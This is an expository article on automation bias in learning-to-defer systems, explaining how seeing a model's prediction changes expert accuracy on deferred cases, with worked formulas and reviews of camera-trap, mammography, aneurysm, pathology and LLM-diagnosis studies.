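# Automation bias when experts see the model's prediction before deciding

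## What learning to defer assumes about the expert

Learning to defer divides decisions between a machine-learning model and a human expert. The system decides some cases itself and passes the others to the expert, and its designers train it so that the model and expert together make as few errors as possible. Most of the theory assumes that an expert, such as a radiologist or a fraud analyst, decides a case the same way whether or not a model has already assessed it. In practice, the expert can often see the model's prediction. Seeing it can change the expert's decision, and some people rely on an automated answer more than its reliability warrants, a tendency known as automation bias. When that happens, the system's accuracy differs from what its designers calculated.

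In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) point out that neural networks can outperform radiologists at detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays, but that many obstacles to full automation remain. They suggest triage as an intermediate step. The network reads every X-ray first. Its reading stands for some of them, and a radiologist reads and decides the rest, which are the deferred cases. Online platforms moderate content in much the same way, with an algorithm filtering out easily detected material and human moderators screening what remains.

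Learning to defer grew out of the older idea of selective prediction, in which a model abstains on cases where its prediction is likely to be wrong. C. K. Chow studied the trade-off between errors and abstentions in 1970. In one common version, the designer sets a constant penalty c for each abstention, and the model predicts only when its confidence is at least 1 − c. In another, the designer caps the share of cases on which the model may abstain. Neither version requires information about who handles the remaining cases.

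Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) named learning to defer in *Predict Responsibly*, and argued that whether a model defers should depend on how well the human would do on the case. Their example is a melanoma detector that does badly on non-pigmented melanomas. Selective prediction would have it abstain on them, but if the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the patient is better off with the model's unreliable prediction. They also proved that selective prediction is a special case of learning to defer, where the human has the same expected loss on every case. Learning to defer is designed to make use of the fact that real doctors are better at some cases than at others.

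### The system risk

The quantity that a designer tries to make small is the system risk, the average loss of model and expert taken together:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-r(x))\cdot \mathrm{loss}(m(x),y) \;+\; r(x)\cdot \mathrm{loss}(h(x),y)\big]$$

Here x is the case (the film and whatever data come with it) and y is the true answer. The model's answer is m(x) and the expert's is h(x). The deferral rule r(x) equals 1 if the system passes the case to the expert and 0 if the model's answer stands. The loss is usually 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and the symbol E stands for the average over all the cases that the system will meet. Since r(x) is either 0 or 1, only one of the two terms counts on any given film. (Letters vary between papers. Mozannar and Sontag write h for the model and M for the expert.)

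Mozannar and Sontag show that the best rule under this loss is to defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right on such a case as the model's best answer is. Suppose the model's best answer on a film has a 70% chance of being correct, and radiologists get 85% of such films right (both numbers are invented). Deferring cuts the expected error from 30% to 15%. But if radiologists who had read the model's answer got only 68% of these films right, the system would make fewer errors by using the model's answer.

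Minimising the system risk directly is computationally hard, so Mozannar and Sontag train on a substitute loss that has the same optimum. The network has an extra output for "defer" alongside those for the possible answers. Training prediction and deferral together also lets a model of limited capacity specialise in the films that the expert reads less well, because it can defer on the others.

### Where the expert's decisions come from

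No formula describes how a radiologist decides, so h(x) has to come from data. Mozannar and Sontag assume a set of past cases, each with its true answer and a sample of the expert's decision. In practice, these decisions are either simulated or taken from labels that people gave earlier without seeing a model's prediction.

Much of the early work used simulated experts that could not have reacted to seeing the model's prediction. For one image-recognition experiment, Mozannar and Sontag simulated an average annotator by drawing from labels that about fifty crowdworkers had given each image. This expert was right 95.2% of the time, and the combined system reached 96.3%. For chest X-rays, they invented an expert that was correct with one fixed probability if the X-ray showed support devices and another if it did not, reasoning that a patient with such devices may have a medical history that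 the expert knows about. Madras and colleagues trained a second classifier to act as the expert and gave it information that the model lacked.

The difficulty remains even when the labels come from people. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) built a deferral system for detecting whether an animal is present in wildlife photographs from the Serengeti. Their model gives each photograph a score between 0 and 1, and the system defers when the score falls inside a chosen interval. They chose the interval with the highest accuracy on labels from volunteers, subject to a limit on how many photographs people would have to review. On these data an individual volunteer was right 96.1% of the time and the model 97.2%, while a perfect choice between the two for every photograph would have reached 99.4%. The volunteers labelled the photographs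 before there was any deferral system, so these figures don't show whether the same people would do as well when a photograph arrives with the model's prediction. Bondi and colleagues went on to test this.

Most evaluations do not include that test. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers usually collect independent decisions from people and from the model on all the cases, then calculate what various ways of combining them would have produced.

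Old labels can also mislead when the experts saw a model's prediction before deciding. Fraud analysts, for example, commonly read a model's score before they judge a purchase, so the model has already influenced the decisions in a bank's log. A designer who trains on that log as if it recorded independent human judgement starts with the wrong h(x).

### The fixed-expert assumption

Two symbols help here. Let h₀(x) be the unaided decision, which the expert makes with no model involved, and h₁(x) the aided decision, which the same expert makes after seeing the model's output. The fixed-expert assumption is that the two behave identically: for any case, and for every possible answer a,

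$$P(h_1(x)=a \mid x,y) \;=\; P(h_0(x)=a \mid x,y).$$

If this holds, a designer can measure h₀ in advance, put it into the system risk, and get the right figure for the deployed system. The figure is also right under a weaker condition, that the expected loss on deferred cases stays the same. For example, a radiologist who changes her mind on ten films, five times for the better and five for the worse, leaves the average loss unchanged.

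The literature openly assumes that the expert is fixed. Madras and colleagues call the decision-maker's function "a fixed, unknown black-box", and *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines an expert as "a fixed predictor". A fixed expert can still be inconsistent or inaccurate. In one experiment, Madras and colleagues flipped the simulated expert's answers 30% of the time for part of the population, and the assumption still held because the flips did not depend on the model.

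Learning to defer does not require human and model errors to be uncorrelated. If the network and the radiologist both tend to miss the same faint pneumonias, there is less to gain from deferring those films, and the system risk computed from past labels will correctly be higher. This correlation exists even when the radiologist doesn't see the model's prediction, so the data already contain it. But data from unaided experts cannot include cases where a radiologist who would have caught a pneumonia sees the model's prediction of "no pneumonia" and accepts it, because there the prediction itself causes her to make the model's error.

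The assumption can also fail when the expert doesn't see a prediction. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Much of the Same* that a lopsided mix of classes among the deferred cases lowers human accuracy.

How much strain the assumption is under depends on what the expert sees, and three deployments need separating.

In the first, the system hides its prediction and the radiologist sees only the film. This comes closest to the conditions under which the old labels were made. It still may not match them, because the system usually sends the radiologist a deferral notice, and knowing that the model declined to decide the case is itself information.

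In the second deployment, the radiologist sees the model's prediction only on deferred cases. The system defers cases where the model is weak relative to the expert, so she sees its advice only where that advice tends to be poor. Joint training makes this worse. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) note that a model that specialises in the non-deferred cases learns next to nothing about the deferred ones. They conclude that learning to defer is unsuitable where the model is also supposed to advise the human.

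The third deployment shows the prediction on every case and leaves every decision to the expert, so strictly speaking there is no deferral. The system risk is then E[loss(h₁(x), y)], where h₁(x) is the expert's decision after seeing the prediction. The unaided decision does not appear in it.

A patient can fall under more than one of these headings. Jabbour and colleagues studied acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes that can occur together. Their tool could show its scores for two of the causes and withhold the score for the third.

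### Automation bias, anchoring and under-reliance

Automation bias means relying on an automated output more than its reliability warrants, so that the person adopts the machine's errors. The term comes from aviation research of the 1990s, in which Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues studied how people use automated cockpit aids. They distinguished errors of commission from errors of omission. An error of commission is following wrong advice, as when a doctor prescribes antibiotics because the network wrongly predicts pneumonia. An error of omission is missing something because the system did not flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks a lesion that the network left unmarked.

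Automation bias means relying on a model more than its reliability warrants, so one wrong answer that an expert copied from a model does not show it. If the model is right 95% of the time on some kind of film and the radiologist 85%, adopting the model's answer is sensible, even though it will sometimes be wrong. The comparison has to use the model's reliability on the kind of case at hand, and its overall reliability can mislead experts about deferred cases. The wildlife model of Bondi and colleagues was right on about 97% of photographs overall, but the system defers in the range of scores where the model is less likely than a person to be right. A volunteer who trusts the model as if it were 97% reliable on a deferred photograph is over-relying on it.

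Anchoring, a term from the psychology of judgement, is the tendency to keep a judgement too close to a value seen beforehand. In the classic 1974 demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects and then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Subjects who had seen a higher number gave higher estimates. They had no reason to trust the wheel, so anchoring, unlike automation bias, does not depend on trust in the source. Researchers do not always distinguish the two (Bondi and colleagues describe excessive reliance on AI predictions as anchoring bias), and when a radiologist's estimate moves towards a displayed probability, it can be hard to tell which bias is responsible.

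Under-reliance, the opposite failure, means giving a model's output less weight than its reliability warrants. In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini treat both failures as miscalibrated reliance among clinicians and call them misuse and disuse, terms human-factors researchers were already using for automation in the 1990s. Seeing the model make a mistake can trigger under-reliance, because people may then distrust it. An expert who completely ignores the model satisfies the fixed-expert assumption, since her aided and unaided decisions are the same, but she loses any useful information in its output.

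### When the assumption came into question

Bondi and colleagues wrote in December 2021 that most earlier work assumed people behave the same in a team with an AI system as they do alone. In their experiment, showing people the model's prediction changed their accuracy on deferred cases.

Leitão and colleagues followed in July 2022 with a list of objections drawn largely from fraud detection. Several bear on the fixed-expert assumption, though the paper does not name it. Besides the problem with models that have to give advice, they observe that learning to defer needs a human decision on every training case, whereas fraud analysts may review only the hardest 5% or so of purchases. They add that decision-makers change their behaviour as they learn and revise their beliefs, which the method cannot model.

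*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) extends learning to defer by treating the expert's answer as a function of both the case and the advice shown with it. The system chooses both the expert and the advice. With no advice, this reduces to ordinary learning to defer. Because "no advice" is always an option, the best possible policy can never do worse than the best policy without advice. That guarantee holds only if the system knows how each expert responds to each piece of advice. In this model, the same expert given the same case and advice still always gives the same answer. Learning how a human expert responds to advice requires recording their decisions with the advice on the screen, because labels collected without advice don't contain this information.

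## How showing the prediction changes accuracy on deferred cases

A prediction on the screen can correct a radiologist or mislead her, depending on whether it is right. Let p be the share of displayed predictions that are right. Let u be her unaided accuracy on the deferred films that the model reads correctly, and w her unaided accuracy on those that it misreads. If she never sees the predictions, her accuracy on deferred films is

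$$p\,u+(1-p)\,w$$

Seeing a right prediction raises her accuracy by an amount g, the gain, because she drops some wrong answers of her own. Seeing a wrong prediction lowers it by an amount l, the loss, because she drops some right ones. With the predictions on the screen, her accuracy is

$$p\,(u+g)+(1-p)\,(w-l)$$

so showing them changes it by

$$p\,g-(1-p)\,l$$

This is the average change in accuracy from showing the prediction on deferred films. It is zero when p = l/(g + l), and showing the prediction helps only when p is higher. If g and l are equal, the model has to be right more than half the time. If a wrong prediction lowers accuracy twice as much as a right one raises it, the model has to be right more than two-thirds of the time.

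In an invented example, a model defers 100 films to a radiologist, and its predictions are right on 60 of them and wrong on 40. Without seeing the predictions, she reads 48 of the 60 and 28 of the 40 correctly, for a total of 76. When she sees them, she reads 51 of the 60 correctly (a gain of 5 percentage points) and 24 of the 40 (a loss of 10 percentage points), so her total falls to 75 even though most of the predictions are right.

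If an expert ignores the model, her gain and loss are both zero. If she copies every prediction, her gain and loss are as large as possible, 1 − u and w respectively, and her accuracy becomes p. Most experts fall between these extremes.

### Why deferral makes the display more harmful

A model is less accurate on the cases it defers. In Bondi and colleagues' wildlife system, the model was right on 97.8% of the photographs it decided itself and 57.7% of the 1,297 it deferred.

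A displayed prediction can correct the expert's answer only when she would have been wrong and the model is right, and can spoil it only when she would have been right and the model is wrong. A learning-to-defer system selects cases on which the expert is right more often than the model, so when the two disagree and one of them is right, it is usually the expert. If she switches to the model's answer equally often whether she or the model is right, she will therefore lose more right answers than she gains. Her accuracy changes by s(p − a), where p is the model's accuracy on these cases, a is her unaided accuracy on them, and s is the share of disagreements in which she adopts the model's answer. If the system has deferred the right cases, p is below a and the change is negative. She can avoid this loss while still using the predictions only if she can tell good ones from bad ones, which is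 often hardest on deferred cases.

### The camera-trap experiment

Bondi and colleagues tested this with 198 lay participants from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. The photographs came from camera traps in the Serengeti, which take a picture when something moves nearby. Wind and heat also trigger them, and about seven in ten pictures contain no animal. Participants rated whether an animal was present on a scale from "definitely not" to "definitely".

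The survey began with an explanation of the task and the AI model, including the fact that the model sometimes defers. After ten practice photographs with the model's help, each participant judged 80 photographs without being told that the model had deferred on all of them. They saw 20 photographs under each of four conditions: no message, a deferral notice only, the model's prediction only, and both. The researchers varied which photographs appeared in each condition so that they could compare answers to the same photograph across conditions.

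Participants did best when they saw the deferral notice without the prediction. The researchers report exact means for the two conditions without a prediction, and the averages they give across conditions imply the other two:

| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No deferral notice | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Deferral notice | 61.9% | about 59% |

Showing the prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%, averaged over the conditions with and without the deferral notice. Showing the notice raised accuracy from 57.4% to 60.4%, averaged over the conditions with and without the prediction. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people took the notice as a sign that the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder, and suggest collecting response times to test this.

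The researchers calculated a conformity score for each photograph to measure how far people followed the model. The score was the share of participants who agreed with the model when they saw its prediction, minus the share who agreed when they saw no message. It averaged 8 percentage points, rising to 11.6 when participants were unsure of their own answers and falling to 4.5 when they were confident. People follow the model most when they are unsure, and a deferral system tends to send them photographs they are unsure about.

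The researchers separated the photographs that the model classified correctly from those it got wrong. On the correct ones, seeing the prediction without a notice raised accuracy by 5.1 points over seeing no message. On the wrong ones, it lowered accuracy by 8.7 points, to 41.9%, which is worse than chance. Accuracy on those photographs was close to chance under the other three conditions. A deferral notice beside a wrong prediction therefore seems to have prevented most of this drop, although participants who saw both messages were still about three points less accurate overall than those who saw only the notice.

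With these figures, g is 5.1 and l is 8.7. The model was right on exactly half the photographs, so the change in accuracy is

$$0.5\times 5.1-0.5\times 8.7=-1.8\ \text{points}$$

and the break-even point is 8.7/(5.1 + 8.7), or about 63%. The model would have had to be right on more than 63% of the photographs for its predictions to help.

### Why wrong predictions cost more than right ones gained

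Bondi and colleagues attribute the imbalance to how often people already agreed with the model, which left fewer answers for a correct prediction to change. When participants saw no message, 69.6% of their answers matched the model's prediction on photographs it had classified correctly, and 44.9% did on photographs it had got wrong.

These agreement figures are inconsistent with the accuracy figures in the same paper. In a yes-or-no task, anyone who disagrees with a wrong model is right, so agreement of 44.9% on the misclassified photographs implies accuracy of 55.1%. Agreement of 69.6% on the correctly classified ones implies the same accuracy. The paper reports accuracies of 50.5% and 66.3%. It says they cover both conditions without a prediction, but their average, 58.4%, is the mean for the no-message condition alone. Pooling the two conditions would give about 60.2%.

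The explanation holds with either set of figures. By the accuracy figures, 33.7% of answers on the correctly classified photographs were wrong, and the 5.1-point gain is about 15% of those. On the misclassified photographs, 50.5% of answers were right, and the 8.7-point loss is about 17% of those. The agreement figures give about 17% and 16%. Either way, participants adopted the model's answer in roughly one disagreement in six, whether the model was right or wrong. They lost accuracy mainly because they had been right in more of those disagreements than the model had.

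### How far the result carries

The model was right on 50% of these photographs because the researchers picked equal numbers on which it was right and wrong, with and without animals. In the full set of deferred photographs, it was right 57.7% of the time. If the gain from correct predictions and the loss from wrong ones stayed the same, showing the predictions there would lower accuracy by about 0.7 points instead of 1.8. The break-even point of 63% is not far above 57.7%, and it comes from only 40 photographs of each kind, so I would not expect a second sample to reproduce it exactly.

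The practice round may also have encouraged people to trust the model too much, because the model was right on nine of the ten practice photographs but only half of those in the test. The experiment can't show how people would respond after learning the model's record on deferred photographs.

Then there is the question of expertise. Only two domain experts, people who worked with the Serengeti photographs, took the same survey. The deferral notice helped both of them, while the rest of the pattern differed somewhat from the lay participants'. Two people are too few to settle anything, and Bondi and colleagues themselves write that their specific results are "not likely to be robust across datasets", uses or levels of expertise. (Jabbour and colleagues later studied withheld predictions with clinicians.)

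In a fact-checking experiment, showing people the model's output on deferred cases had almost no effect on accuracy. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked lay participants to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. The language model GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers calibrated these estimates so that, for example, about 70% of the statements given a 70% probability were true. Their system decided the statements on which the model was confident and sent the rest to people. The system's accuracy was 74.9% when people saw the probability and 74.7% when they did not, a difference well within chance.

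The form of the display probably explains some of the contrast. In the camera-trap study, participants shown only a prediction read that the model "predicts no animal present", with no indication of how uncertain that prediction was. A 55% probability that a statement is true gives a fact-checker very little reason to favor either answer, so both the gain and the loss in accuracy should be small. The fact-checkers also knew that the probabilities were calibrated, and they saw the correct answer after every statement.

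### Team accuracy simulated from old labels

Designers usually calculate a deferral system's accuracy from stored human answers, without running the system. *Who Should Predict?* (2023), which compares methods for learning to defer on a range of datasets, reports team accuracy this way. It also varies the deferral threshold, the cut-off for sending cases to the human, and plots accuracy against the share of cases the model decides, using the same stored human answers at every threshold.

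If people will see the predictions in the deployed system, this calculation leaves out p·g − (1 − p)·l on every deferred case. The omission can have very little effect on the overall figure when few cases are deferred. Bondi and colleagues chose to defer about 1% of photographs, which they estimated would cut a month's reviewing from 302 hours to about three. At that rate, an error of 0.7 points on the deferred photographs changes the system's total accuracy by less than a hundredth of a point.

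If the experiment's figures held for the full set of deferred photographs, lay participants who saw no message would get 59.6% of them right, compared with 57.7% for the model. If they saw the prediction, they would get 58.9% right. Showing the prediction would therefore remove more than a third of the accuracy gained by deferring to a person. This rough calculation ignores the benefit of a deferral notice, which was larger than the harm from the prediction. It still suggests that designers should check accuracy on deferred cases separately, because the change would be hard to see in an average that includes thousands of easy photographs.

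Old labels can also make a system look worse than it is. Agarwal and colleagues tested a version of their system in which people judged every statement and saw one of three probabilities that it was true (24%, 57% or 81%), each an average for a group of statements. The researchers compared people's accuracy with a forecast based on participants who knew only that about 65% of all statements were true. For statements the model rated likely to be false, the forecast was 61% and people got 73% right. For those it rated likely to be true, the forecast was 74% and people got 78% right. The model's leaning was correct on roughly 76% and 81% of these statements, respectively, so p was high and showing its output helped. The labels underestimated aided accuracy by up to 12 points, whereas in the camera-trap study they overestimated it.

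This is why Bondi and colleagues argue that designers have to measure a team's accuracy with people taking part.

### Thresholds that send the wrong cases

An error in the simulated accuracy also affects which cases the system defers. A threshold tuned on old labels sends a case to the expert when the expert's unaided accuracy is high enough to justify it. If the expert will see the prediction, the designer should use the expert's aided accuracy instead. Suppose a wildlife project considers human review worthwhile only if it adds at least 1.5 points of accuracy on the photographs reviewed. By the rough figures above, review adds 1.9 points when reviewers don't see the prediction and 1.2 when they do. A threshold tuned on the old labels would send these photographs to reviewers even if they will see the prediction, and the project would pay for reviews that don't meet its standard.

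In the fact-checking experiment, showing people the model's probability changed which statements the system should send them. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best range was 0.33 to 0.69 when people could see the probability and about 0.39 to 0.68 when they could not. For example, if the model gives a statement a 35% chance of being true, the system will be right 65% of the time if it marks the statement false. People who can see the 35% do slightly better than that, so the system should send them the statement. People who cannot see it have a predicted accuracy of about 64% on the statements they receive, so the system should label the statement itself. Near such a boundary, the person and the model are almost equally accurate, so misplacing it slightly reduces accuracy very little. The loss would be larger where showing the prediction changes the expert's accuracy by many points,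 as it did for statements where the model's probability was well away from 50%.

Moving the threshold can change human accuracy even if the expert never sees a prediction, because it changes the mix of cases she receives. Pesenti and colleagues ran three deferral methods on chest X-rays, setting each to defer about 10% of films overall. The methods deferred between 38% and 48% of films in the rarer class, which made up 3% of the training data. To test how a lopsided mix affects people, the researchers asked 226 lay participants to sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth without seeing any prediction. When half the images showed smooth galaxies, participants classified 72% of the smooth ones correctly. When 90% did, they classified 62% correctly, although the smooth galaxies came from the same pool. Participants may have doubted that so many answers in a row could be the same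 and changed some that were right. A threshold based on labels collected on an even mix would have been wrong for these participants, because using it would have changed the mix and lowered their accuracy.

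## Experiments with clinicians

The camera-trap participants were mostly lay people. In experiments with clinicians, the clinician usually sees a prediction on every case and makes every decision, so nothing is deferred. These experiments are still relevant to deferral because they show how far trained experts follow incorrect predictions.

Some of the best-known experiments never measured the clinicians' unaided decisions, so their figures are limited evidence of how much harm wrong predictions do.

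### Mammograms with planted errors

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with the help of a supposed AI system, whose suggestions the researchers had chosen themselves. The radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard grade that helps doctors decide on the next step in care. The suggested category was correct for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

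The radiologists gave the correct category this often:

| Readers | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

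Nobody in the experiment read mammograms without suggestions, a limitation that the researchers acknowledged, as the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging reported. Each reader's two figures also come from different mammograms, so the difference between the figures in a row can't simply be read as a fall in accuracy caused by wrong suggestions. If the mammograms were equally hard and correct suggestions never lowered accuracy, unaided accuracy would be no higher than the figures in the middle column. Wrong suggestions would then have lowered accuracy by at most 60 percentage points for inexperienced readers and 37 for very experienced readers. The real losses could be a good deal smaller, because the middle column includes any gains from correct suggestions.

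The experiment opened with a run of correct suggestions, so it may have partly measured reasonable trust in a misleading record, as with the practice round in the camera-trap study.

Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, tried two remedies in a pilot study with 92 radiologists. Each radiologist graded both breasts in 15 mammograms, and the AI's suggestion for each breast stayed hidden until the radiologist clicked a button. Of the 30 suggestions, 8 were wrong. Six were off by one category and two by two, and half of the eight were too high.

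One remedy was to explain the AI's suggestions. Some radiologists saw only the suggested category, some could also open a heatmap marking the suspicious areas, and some could open both the heatmap and a list of the features that had supposedly contributed to the suggestion. The other remedy was a video, shown beforehand, that described the strengths of medical AI, its weaknesses, or both. Radiologists in every group followed both correct and incorrect suggestions, and neither remedy did much to stop this. Each of the seven groups had only about 13 radiologists, so the pilot could easily have missed a modest benefit. The heatmaps also didn't explain any real model's reasoning, because a senior radiologist had drawn them by hand.

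### Experiments that measured unaided decisions

Jabbour and colleagues tested explanations on a larger scale in their trial *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (*JAMA*, 2023). They gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged two cases without AI, then three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older.

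Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The standard model raised it by 2.9 points, and the biased models lowered it by 11.3 points. Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that the model had relied on. With heatmaps, the standard model raised accuracy by 4.4 points and the biased models lowered it by 9.1 points. The small improvement with the biased models could have been due to chance. These results agree with the mammography pilot, and because this experiment also measured accuracy without AI, it shows that clinicians did worse with wrong predictions than with none.

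In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), Kim, Schramm and colleagues used real errors made by a commercial product. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on 20 brain scans, reading each scan once with the software's marks and once without, at least four weeks apart. On ten of the scans, the software had marked at least one harmless structure, such as a loop in a blood vessel, as an aneurysm. Before starting, the radiologists saw five examples in which the marks were right. The researchers also told them to look at the marks before the plain scan, which may itself have increased the marks' influence.

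The clearest change was among the three radiologists with a year or less of experience in neuroradiology. Without the software, they rated 19 out of 30 falsely marked places "certainly not" an aneurysm. When they could see the marks, they gave that rating to only 7. They also recommended follow-up MRI scans for 21 of these places with the marks, compared with 9 without them.

Yet the same three radiologists gained the most from the software. They found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. Their specificity, the share of patients without an aneurysm whom they correctly cleared, fell from 81% to 66%, though with so few readings the fall could have been due to chance. Across all nine radiologists, the share of aneurysms found rose from 88% to 97%, specificity stayed at 79%, and average reading time fell from 179 seconds to 136.

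Some of the radiologists' comments suggest that a prediction can change a radiologist's decision without changing their opinion of the scan. Two told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up a marked finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. Old labels cannot capture this legal pressure, and better judgement would not remove it.

### Estimates of tumour cells

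Pathologists often have to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts do this for 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a model's estimate shown. In each round, half the images had a ten-second time limit. The estimates came from a working model, and the researchers did not add errors to them. The model was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial mistakes on the rest.

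With the model's help, the experts' mean error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the limit. To count harmful changes, the researchers used a cut-off of 25% tumour cells, the minimum needed for one kind of DNA sequencing, and treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of the cut-off as the true value. In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, the expert switched to the model's side of the cut-off. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 made a correct estimate wrong.

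The model's predictions brought experts' estimates closer to the truth on average. But when experts moved their estimates across the cut-off to match the model's prediction, they went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. The model's usefulness therefore depends partly on whether the next decision uses the percentage itself or only which side of the cut-off it falls on.

Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 answers that changed from right to wrong as an automation bias rate of about 7%, in line with the 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies. The denominator is all 560 estimates, including those where the model was right or the expert was wrong from the start. The rate must have been higher among cases where the expert was initially right and the model was wrong. However, an expert whose first estimate was close to 25% might have crossed that threshold on a second look even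 without the model. The experts did not repeat the task unaided, so the study can't show how many of the 38 changes would have happened anyway.

The researchers also measured anchoring with a regression that predicted each aided estimate from the expert's earlier estimate (weight 0.55) and the model's estimate (weight 0.44). Ignoring the constant term, an expert who first said 20% and then saw a model estimate of 40% would move to about 29%, crossing the cut-off.

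A weight of 0.44 is not in itself a sign of bias. Averaging the two estimates is best if the expert and the model are equally accurate and make unrelated errors, and in other experiments radiologists gave AI too little weight. The experts moved even towards the model's poor estimates, though less than towards its good ones, which is stronger evidence of anchoring.

Time pressure raised the weight clinicians gave the model's prediction from 0.41 to 0.48. There were 19 harmful crossings with the time limit and 19 without, but the estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 points with the limit and 19.4 without. With so few cases, that difference is suggestive at most.

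Experts who were confident in their unaided estimates followed the model slightly less, and those who were confident in their aided estimates followed it more. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that feeling confident while using AI may increase reliance on it. Relying on the model could also increase confidence, since an expert who has just moved towards the model's answer may feel surer because the two now agree.

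### Wrong advice from language models

Unlike a mark on a scan, a chatbot's advice is usually a diagnosis with reasons, and checking it can take as much thought as making the diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

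Other physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The group given unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and the group whose advice contained planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. Participants did not have to consult the advice, and about 70% of each group did, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors.

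The 14-point difference is an average over all six cases, only three of which contained errors. If those three account for the whole difference, it averaged about 28 points on them. The comparison group read unaltered advice, so the difference combines the harm done by wrong advice with the loss of any help the unaltered advice gave. The trial had no group working without AI, which would have been needed to separate the two. It also had no group of untrained physicians, so it shows that the course did not make these physicians immune to wrong advice, but not whether the course helped.

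*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment that gave physicians the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases, so physicians may not be responding to automation in particular. This distinction hardly matters to someone designing a deferral system, because the aided decision is wrong either way.

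*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a later trial that tested adding a warning to the AI's advice. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained planted errors in three cases. One group saw only the advice. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a red, amber or green rating of each recommendation, and scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

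The rating came from three other language models' assessments of the recommendation. Physicians who saw it therefore had more information about which recommendations to doubt, and they may have done better for that reason rather than because they had become more critical in general.

In trials without planted errors, physicians can also underuse a good model. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 American physicians worked through complex cases with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are now old models. The harm in the trials with planted errors doesn't depend on how often a model errs on its own, but physicians might trust a newer model more.

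### How far experience protects

Less experienced clinicians followed wrong suggestions more often than senior colleagues in every study that compared the two groups. Opinions differ on whether enough experience removes the effect, and the evidence that it does comes from very few people.

In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, even the very experienced readers gave the right BI-RADS category less than half the time when the suggested category was wrong. In Kim and colleagues' study, the three most experienced radiologists were apparently not influenced by false marks. They rated 19 of the 30 falsely marked places "certainly not" an aneurysm without the software and 19 with it. Three radiologists are too few to establish that neuroradiologists in general are unaffected. These three could also check the plain scan, and a specialist may find it easier to dismiss a falsely marked vessel than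 a BI-RADS category one step too high.

In the pathology experiment, reliance on the model fell more gradually with experience. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance on a scale from 0 (ignoring the model) to 1 (adopting its estimate completely). They sorted the experts into four bands of experience, and reliance was 0.06 lower in each successive band. For an expert of average confidence, their statistical analysis puts reliance at about 0.65 with less than five years of experience and about 0.47 with more than fifteen, which is still almost halfway towards the model's estimate. Only two of the 28 experts were in the lowest band.

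Experience also affects how much a clinician can gain from the software. The juniors in Kim and colleagues' study had been missing almost a third of aneurysms, so they had good reason to rely on it. The seniors already found nearly all of them, so it could add little. Relying less on the software is therefore not always a sign of better judgement. Because the benefit depends on experience, a designer can't measure aided accuracy on residents and assume the same figures for consultants.

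### Detection in screening programmes

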